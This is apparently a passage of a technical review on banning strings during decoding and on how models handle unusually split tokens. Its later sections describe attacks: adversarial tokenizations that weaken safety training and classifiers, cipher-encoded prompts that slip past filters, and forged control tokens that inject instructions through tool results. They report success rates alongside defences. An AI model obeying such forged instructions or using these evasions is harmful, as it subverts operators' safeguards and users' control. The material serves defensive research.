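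### Taboo: instructions, masks and backtracking

Candussio and colleagues' Taboo experiment gave the models a task they could complete despite the ban. It compared an instruction with two other methods, a fixed mask and backtracking. The backtracking method checked the stem and dictionary form of each complete word against the forbidden list.

The table gives the results as percentages of the 194 cards. One description can have several faults, so the columns overlap.

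| Model and method | Complied | Used a forbidden word | Used only a related form | Revealed the target word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction | 91.2 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, mask | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, backtracking | 96.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, instruction | 72.2 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 3.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, mask | 82.5 | 0 | 0 | 17.5 |
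| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, backtracking | 82.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, instruction | 97.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, mask | 92.3 | 0 | 0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning, backtracking | 87.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 12.4 |

Reasoning raised compliance with the instruction from 72.2% to 97.4%, but it also caused the model to reach its token limit before finishing the description for up to 2.1% of cards.

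The mask stopped every forbidden word and related form, and adding the target word to the list would prevent most of its remaining failures. Backtracking left a few violations in gpt-oss-20b, equivalent to about three cards with reasoning and one without, although the paper's text reports none.

Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the concepts inside Gemma. They found the internal feature most strongly associated with each forbidden word, then pushed the model's activations away from those features as it wrote. Only 55.7% of the descriptions complied, and 31.4% contained a forbidden word.

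Compliance doesn't measure whether a description is useful, so eight people tried to guess the target words from the descriptions. They succeeded with 38.1% (24 of 63) of those written under a mask or backtracking, 31.0% of those written with the internal method and 23.4% (15 of 64) of those written under an instruction. Candussio and colleagues suggest that instructed models became overly cautious and vague, but in samples this small, chance could explain the difference between the highest and lowest rates. When people wrote the descriptions, other people guessed the target word for at least 85% of them.

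Some models avoided the forbidden Italian words by changing language. This happened in about four of the 63 descriptions written under a mask or backtracking, in 13 of the 29 written with the internal method, and in none written under an instruction. This is a specification gap, since a list of Italian words does not cover foreign words with the same meaning.

### How Antislop backtracks

Paech and colleagues designed the Antislop sampler to remove clichés from stories, such as "voice barely above a whisper". Like other backtracking methods, the sampler searches the written text and returns to the first token of any banned phrase it finds. Instead of masking that token, it lowers the token's probability:

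p(new) = p(old) × 10^(−10s)

The developer sets the ban's strength s between 0 and 1. At 0 it has no effect, and at 1 it cuts the token's probability to one ten-billionth of what it was. The sampler then discards any token that is too improbable relative to the most probable one, and samples again. If it picks the same first token as before, it keeps the phrase and ignores the violation at that position from then on. This prevents an endless loop and allows a discouraged word when the model has no sensible alternative.

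In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, but the developer has put "tapestry" on the list with a strength of 0.2. The model assigns "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", 0.0005. The formula lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which leaves "Mural" about a twentieth as likely. The sampler discards tokens that are less than a tenth as likely as the top one, so "Tapestry" is the only choice left and the word stays in the essay. At a strength of 0.4, "Tapestry" would fall to about 0.0001 and "Mural" would be five times as likely.

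Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Gemma 3 12B with 1,000 story prompts and lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases. The sampler removed every banned phrase, and GPT-5 rated the stories slightly higher than those written without a ban. A fixed token ban lowered quality from about 68 out of 100 to 28 on the longest list. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of the phrases in ordinary stories but still allowed a phrase when the model was specifically prompted to use it.

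The main drawback of backtracking is that it slows generation. It reduced the amount of text generated per second by 69% with 1,000 banned phrases and by 96% with 8,000. Part of this loss comes from the implementation, which requests text in chunks and checks each chunk only when it is complete. To avoid the delay, Paech and colleagues also trained models to prefer the alternatives that the sampler had found. With Gemma, this training removed 83% to 92% of the phrases and barely changed the quality of the stories, but it cannot guarantee that a phrase never appears.

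The sampler ignores a banned phrase that has a letter directly before or after it, so a ban on "cat" leaves "cation" alone but also misses "cats". In the published configuration, the sampler also keeps a banned phrase if it finds no plausible replacement. These settings suit a list of clichés but would be dangerous if the banned string were an access key.

### Leaks, over-blocking and quality

No experiment compared all the methods on the same task. The figures in the table come from different models and lists, so they are not directly comparable.

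| Method | Leaks | Over-blocking | Quality or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 5% to 44% of answers in Rana's test, depending on the word | none by force, but the model may become overcautious | fewest correct guesses in Taboo |
| Fixed token mask | none in Taboo | 469 tokens masked per Taboo card on average | 28 out of 100 with 8,000 phrases |
| Mask that tracks characters | at most 0.064% of items in Kim and Choi's test of whole-format bans | none beyond the rule itself | fragments and misspellings |
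| Backtracking | up to 1.5% of Taboo cards; none in Antislop's main test | little beyond the rule itself | good stories, but up to 96% slower |

A ban harms the writing more when the model would need the forbidden text more often. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) rewrote the first 200 paragraphs of *The Great Gatsby* without particular letters. Removing any one of the 16 rarest letters left the text about equally close to the original. Banning more common letters, or several at once, changed the meaning more and caused more grammatical mistakes.

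In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral 7B to write without a given vowel. Masking every token that contains the letter enforces this rule exactly, so over-blocking cannot explain poor results. When the model had to summarize the history of artificial intelligence without the letter "a", the masked output included "investiging computionl modeles" and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones. Under the mask, the model could begin words that it could not finish correctly.

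A method that samples from the exact distribution restarts from the beginning after each violation, with the failed draft ruled out. In the same example, it had the opposite problem and produced only the title "History of Intelligence", because nearly every draft soon contained the banned letter and the test allowed at most 2,000 calls to the model.

Melcer and colleagues propose a compromise called AprAD. After a violation, it lowers the probability of the sequence that failed and goes through the draft again from the start. It always keeps a token whose probability has not fallen, and keeps any other token with a probability equal to its new probability divided by its old one. It replaces the first token it rejects and continues generating from there. This usually preserves most of the draft, but it can go back past the start of the forbidden string if earlier words made the violation likely.

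In the small example model with a ban on "cab", AprAD would write "cas" about 13% of the time, compared with 9% under exact sampling, 50% under stepwise masking and 5% under backtracking. In the test that banned the letter "a", AprAD produced a readable paragraph that included the phrases "intelligent technology" and "pioneering minds".

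## Experiments on text split in unusual ways

A token ban can make a model write a word in tokens that rarely or never appeared together in its training data, such as [c, ab] instead of [cab]. The model then generates the rest of its reply with those tokens as context. Anyone who controls the token IDs in a prompt can also give a model unusual splits directly. In both cases, the consequences depend on whether the model can still interpret the text correctly.

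### How much meaning survives

Zheng and colleagues tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, from science questions to math word problems. The models received each prompt in its canonical tokenization, in a random tokenization, and split into single characters. The table gives the average share of the canonical score that each model kept.

| Model | Random split | Single characters |
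|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Results varied widely between tasks. With random splits, Qwen lost 1.8 percentage points on a set of hard science questions but 16.8 on a test of what pronouns refer to. OLMo lost 37 points on easy science questions. The models wrote their answers in canonical tokens even when the prompt was split unusually.

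The random splits only divided canonical tokens into smaller ones. For "bcab", which the toy tokenizer encodes as [bc, ab], they would include [b, c, ab] but not [b, cab], because "cab" crosses the boundary between "bc" and "ab".

Finer splits generally lowered the scores further. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found a similarly gradual decline in a small test with 15 multiple-choice questions and models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They measured a split's distance from the canonical one by counting the tokens that must be inserted into the canonical sequence to produce it, ignoring deletions. For "cab", [ca, b] is at distance 2 and [c, a, b] at distance 3. Average accuracy over 128 random splits at each distance fell smoothly as the distance grew. Fifteen questions are too few for precise figures, but the curves show no sudden loss of meaning at any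 distance.

Some unusual splits even improve a model's accuracy. Llama 3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, Llama's accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting the prompt into single characters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%, and at choosing the right description of a piece of code from 68.6% to 82.9%.

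### Why instruction tuning helps

Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, did much worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave them prompts split into single characters, the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 produced text such as "haviin gauests at your hoome". At best, 32% of their words were on a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Most of the improvement came in the first stage of instruction tuning, when a model learns from examples of instructions and responses.

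To find out which part of this stage makes the difference, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model several times, changing one part each time.

| Change to the training | Share of common words in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 78.6% |
| No template between instruction and response | 7.0% |
| Template kept, but responses cut in two instead of real instructions and responses | 18.1% |

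Replacing the chat template with plain "Question" and "Answer" labels did no harm, and neither did training the model to predict the instruction as well as the response. The model seems to need real instructions and responses, with something that marks them as separate turns.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that both base and instruction-tuned models recognize unusually split words but treat them as misspellings. When asked to repeat such a word, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. When shown a real misspelling next to a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens and asked which was misspelled, they chose correctly 48.2% and 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A base model continues a text in the same style, including its apparent mistakes, while an instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently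 however the question is written.

This explanation suggests a risk with token bans that the experiments did not test. When banned text gets through as unusual tokens, those tokens are in the model's own reply, with no turn boundary between them and what comes next, so the model may imitate them. This would fit what Chatzi and colleagues observed in an OpenAI model, which usually repeated an unusual split when the same word came up again. However, the effect may be slight, because a few odd tokens in a normal reply are a much smaller disturbance than a whole prompt in single characters.

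### How models rebuild words

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, studied the internal states of models that receive text as single characters. After each layer, they compared the state at every character with the vectors that represent whole tokens at the model's input. They counted a canonical token as recovered if it was among the five closest matches at any position. In the best layer, three models recovered between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and the test. Counting matches at any position is generous, but the conclusions were the same when they counted only matches at the token's own characters.

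To test whether the models use the recovered words, the researchers removed the part of the internal state that pointed towards each canonical token. Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from the early layers onwards, but hardly at all when they began in the later layers. They also blocked attention between characters of the same token, which reduced recovery when done in the first five layers and lowered accuracy when done from the early layers onwards. The models therefore appear to assemble words from their characters early on and then use the words.

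Across models, the total share of tokens recovered does not predict how much accuracy is lost. On easy science questions, Qwen 2.5 7B recovered at most 54% of the tokens and lost 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70% and lost 35.8 points. Llama recovered most of its tokens only in the middle and late layers, which may be too late to help. Within a model family, larger models had stronger recovery in the early layers and smaller losses. Qwen 2.5 lost 24.5 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 6.7 with 3 billion. Size does not fully explain the losses, since Mistral 7B lost 58.4 points on the same test.

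### Differences between languages

The tests described so far were mostly in English, which tokenizers usually handle well. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. They drew random splits from all possible tokenizations, including those that cross canonical boundaries. The table gives the average drop relative to each model's canonical score.

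| Model | Random split | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama's loss with random splits was about twice the 12.3% that Zheng and colleagues measured for the same model in English. The tasks and the sampling also differed, so language may not account for the whole gap. In the English study, models kept more of their score when they wrote short answers than when they chose from a list, but in the study of 27 languages they kept less.

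In Ghosh and Jyothi's tests, losses were larger in languages that need more tokens per word even in their canonical form. Most of the gap remained when they used only alternative splits within 5% of the canonical length, so extra length is not the main cause. Larger models did somewhat better. On a multilingual reading test, the loss fell from 14.6% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to 10.8% for one with 14 billion.

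The set of 27 languages excludes some that tokenizers handle worst. In nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, Qwen's canonical tokenization is already close to single characters, so there are hardly any alternative tokenizations to test.

### Training on varied splits

Models can often understand text split in unusual ways but still behave differently on it. Geh and colleagues showed that safety training and safety classifiers are weaker on noncanonical tokenizations than on canonical ones. Editing or removing facts in a model is also less reliable on noncanonical tokenizations. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) recovered facts that developers had edited or tried to remove with 38.6% of the alternative tokenizations they tested.

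One possible defence is to train on many splits of the same text. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. After fine-tuning on canonical text, it answered 94% correctly, but its accuracy fell by 29.8 points when the test questions were split randomly. Fine-tuning on randomly split text almost eliminated this loss without reducing accuracy on canonical questions or making the model slower to run. On splits chosen to cause wrong answers, accuracy was 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning and 69.6% after the best form of random fine-tuning.

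A simple way to draw training splits is to repeatedly divide one token into two, but this can miss some splits. For example, it cannot divide "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution", because neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token. Methods that draw evenly from all splits of a given size protected the model better in the worst case.

Ghosh and Jyothi obtained a weaker result when they fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on English science questions and tested it in all their languages. Training on 30 differently split copies of each question raised accuracy on random splits from 71.8% to 74.8%. Accuracy on canonical text rose by about as much, so the relative loss from random splitting stayed at roughly 8.6%. Training on 30 identical canonical copies raised accuracy on random splits to 73.7%, so most of the gain came from repetition. Both studies measured correct answers, so neither shows that this training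 would keep a safety rule working on unusual splits.

### Who chooses the tokens

A more reliable defence is to prevent senders from choosing the tokens. Most hosted services accept only text and encode it themselves. A user who wants the model to read [c, ab] can send only "cab", which the service encodes as [cab]. If a service re-encodes the whole conversation from text at each turn, it also replaces any unusual splits in the model's earlier replies with the standard ones.

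Software that accepts token numbers can retokenize them by decoding them into text and encoding that text again. This matters for developers who run their own servers, because an outside user could send token numbers directly if the developer left that option open. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) sent token numbers straight to vLLM for their experiments in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. Retokenization cannot protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone can run the model without it.

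Safety tests meant to describe a hosted service should reproduce the restriction. Many automated attacks search through token sequences, and some of the sequences they find cannot result from tokenizing any text. Older test software looked for these by decoding the added tokens and re-encoding the resulting text on its own, which misses merges with the surrounding text. In the toy tokenizer, [cab] passes this check, but it can never reach the model after a "b", because "bcab" becomes [bc, ab].

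*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for safety tests, checks for impossible sequences by encoding the whole conversation at once, including the template around each message. In 3,000 runs of one attack, this check caught 2% more impossible sequences than older checks and changed the results of the search in 94% of runs. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older checks were impossible.

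The check, together with other corrections to spaces and end-of-turn tokens, raised the measured success of attacks by up to 28% on some models. A stricter check can have this effect because discarding impossible sequences lets the search try more of the ones that work. The toolkit's developers did not report how much of the increase came from each correction. Tests without these corrections may have made some models look safer than they were.

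### Filters with their own tokenizers

An output filter should read the decoded text, where it can find a string whatever tokens produced it. If the filter is itself a language model, decoding also ensures that it works with a canonical split, because its own tokenizer encodes the text again. It receives the same tokens whether the main model wrote "bcabs" as [bc, abs] or letter by letter.

Those tokens may still differ from the main model's. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a 2026 study, gives an example of how much two tokenizers can differ. Random sequences of 20 tokens from the vocabulary of DeBERTa, a model often used for classification, became about 35 tokens under the tokenizer of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. Random tokens make strange text, so the difference should be smaller for ordinary writing.

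The difference can cause practical problems. A reply that fits within the main model's length limit may be too long for the filter, which then never processes the end. A filter that checks a reply while the model is still writing may receive text that ends inside one of the filter's own tokens, so it has the partial token problem too. Re-encoding the whole text as more arrives corrects the earlier splits but takes more computation.

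The study suggests that differences between tokenizers could help explain why text designed to fool one classifier often fails against another, since a small change tailored to one tokenizer moves the token boundaries in the other. It did not test this explanation.

### Counting characters per token

Some attackers disguise the text itself, for example by writing it backwards, rather than tamper with the tokenizer. A capable model may be able to read such text even when a filter cannot. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) detects it by dividing the number of characters by the number of tokens. Byte-pair encoding creates long tokens for common strings, so disguised text breaks into shorter ones. In one example, an English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary, or 4.8 characters per token. With every letter shifted three places in the alphabet, the same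 passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways, including the cipher, reversed text and binary code. Using four tokenizers and thresholds between 2.69 and 2.92 characters per token, they separated ordinary from encoded prompts with at least 99.1% accuracy for every encoding. The method works on texts as short as about three tokens, so a filter can move a small window through a long prompt to find an encoded passage. It adds almost no computation, because the service has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

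These figures probably overstate the filter's accuracy somewhat, since Zychlinski and Kainan appear to have measured it on the same prompts they used to choose the thresholds. The filter also detects encoded text whether or not it is harmful, so it would flag a developer's harmless block of encoded data.

Language differences are a bigger difficulty, because ordinary Chinese and Arabic have few characters per token and can look like encoded English. Qwen's tokenizer produces close to one token per character in the nine languages that Ghosh and Jyothi set aside, so ordinary Tamil would fall far below the threshold.

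To address this, Zychlinski and Kainan add a second check with GPT-2's tokenizer, which often splits a character from another script into several tokens. Decoding these tokens separately produces extra replacement characters, so the decoded pieces are longer in total than the original text. The check identifies scripts that need different treatment, but they did not test encoded text in those scripts.

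Counting characters per token does not detect unusual splits of ordinary text, because the filter encodes the text itself and so produces only the canonical split. Where callers can supply token IDs, the round-trip test (decode, encode again and compare) is the better check.

### Forged control tokens

Accepting only text can still let outsiders insert control tokens, which chat models use to mark where a turn or a tool result begins and ends. Each control token has a written form, and tokenizers normally convert that form into the token wherever it appears, even inside a user's message or a web page that an agent has opened. Outside text can thus create a boundary that the model treats as genuine, and make a stranger's instruction look like the developer's. The usual remedy is a tokenizer option that encodes the written forms as ordinary text.

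Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, audited the tokenizers of 256 popular chat models and could forge control tokens in all of them. With the option meant to prevent this switched on, 56.6% of the models remained open to forgery, including 84.7% of Qwen models but none from Meta, Google or OpenAI. The option covers only tokens that developers register as special, and many developers register the markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning as ordinary additions. A separate audit by Zhan and colleagues found the same gap in 33 of 67 distinct tokenizer configurations, which 255 of the 400 most downloaded chat models use.

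Yang, Jang and Lim propose a defence called nameless tokenization. It processes message text with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the table linking written forms to control tokens. The software inserts the numbers of the control tokens directly, and only where the template requires them, so no message can produce a control token. The researchers tested 16,415 altered versions of the written forms. The standard tokenizer produced a control token from 27.3% of them, the usual option from 5.1%, and nameless tokenization from none.

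Nameless tokenization produced exactly the same tokens as the standard tokenizer for every harmless prompt in the main tests. Deleting the written forms of markers from messages also prevents forgery, but it damages text that legitimately discusses the markers, such as technical documentation. In 200 tasks that involved copying, counting or editing markers, models answered 59.9% correctly with nameless tokenization, 8.5% with the standard tokenizer and 2.2% when the software deleted the markers.

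A guarantee about tokens does not guarantee the model's behaviour, because the model can still treat the written form as a boundary. The table shows how often five models followed an injected instruction when the developer's instructions described only the task. The tool test covers the two models whose templates support tool results.

| How the instruction was introduced | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
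|---|---|---|
| No marker | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 7.4% |

Forged tool results lost most of their effect, though nearly all of that drop came from one Qwen model. Forged system messages became more effective, perhaps because the instruction now stayed inside the user's turn, where requests normally appear.

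Nameless tokenization helped more when the developer also told the model to treat the user's message as data. In Llama 3.1 8B, that sentence alone cut the success rate of an unmarked instruction to 4.1%, but a forged user turn still succeeded 98.3% of the time. Adding nameless tokenization reduced the forged turn's success rate to 50.0%, and in a Mistral model it reduced the rate from 99.0% to 23.3%.

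Zhan and colleagues measured a larger effect in agents that read a forged message inside a tool result. They compared prompts whose text was identical but whose markers were encoded as either control tokens or ordinary tokens. Ordinary tokens make the prompt longer, so they added tokens elsewhere in the control-token version to match the length. The last column shows results for a separate set of cases in which an attacker could try more than 100 other spellings of the markers.

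| Model | Control tokens | Ordinary tokens | Ordinary tokens, other spellings tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.8% | 39.7% | 92.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.1% | 11.1% | 70.4% |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 84.8% | 26.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 83.4% | 75.3% | 81.2% |

Qwen3 8B gained little protection because it usually recognized the forged boundary from its text while reasoning. With reasoning switched off, the difference between the two versions grew from 8 to 50 points. When the attacker could try other spellings, the defence lowered the attacker's success rate by only 2 to 12 points across the four models. The defence stops the simplest forgeries, but an agent that reads outside text still needs other protection, such as limits on what its tools can do.

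A text log cannot show whether the defence worked, because both versions of a prompt look the same in it. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend recording the token IDs the model received.
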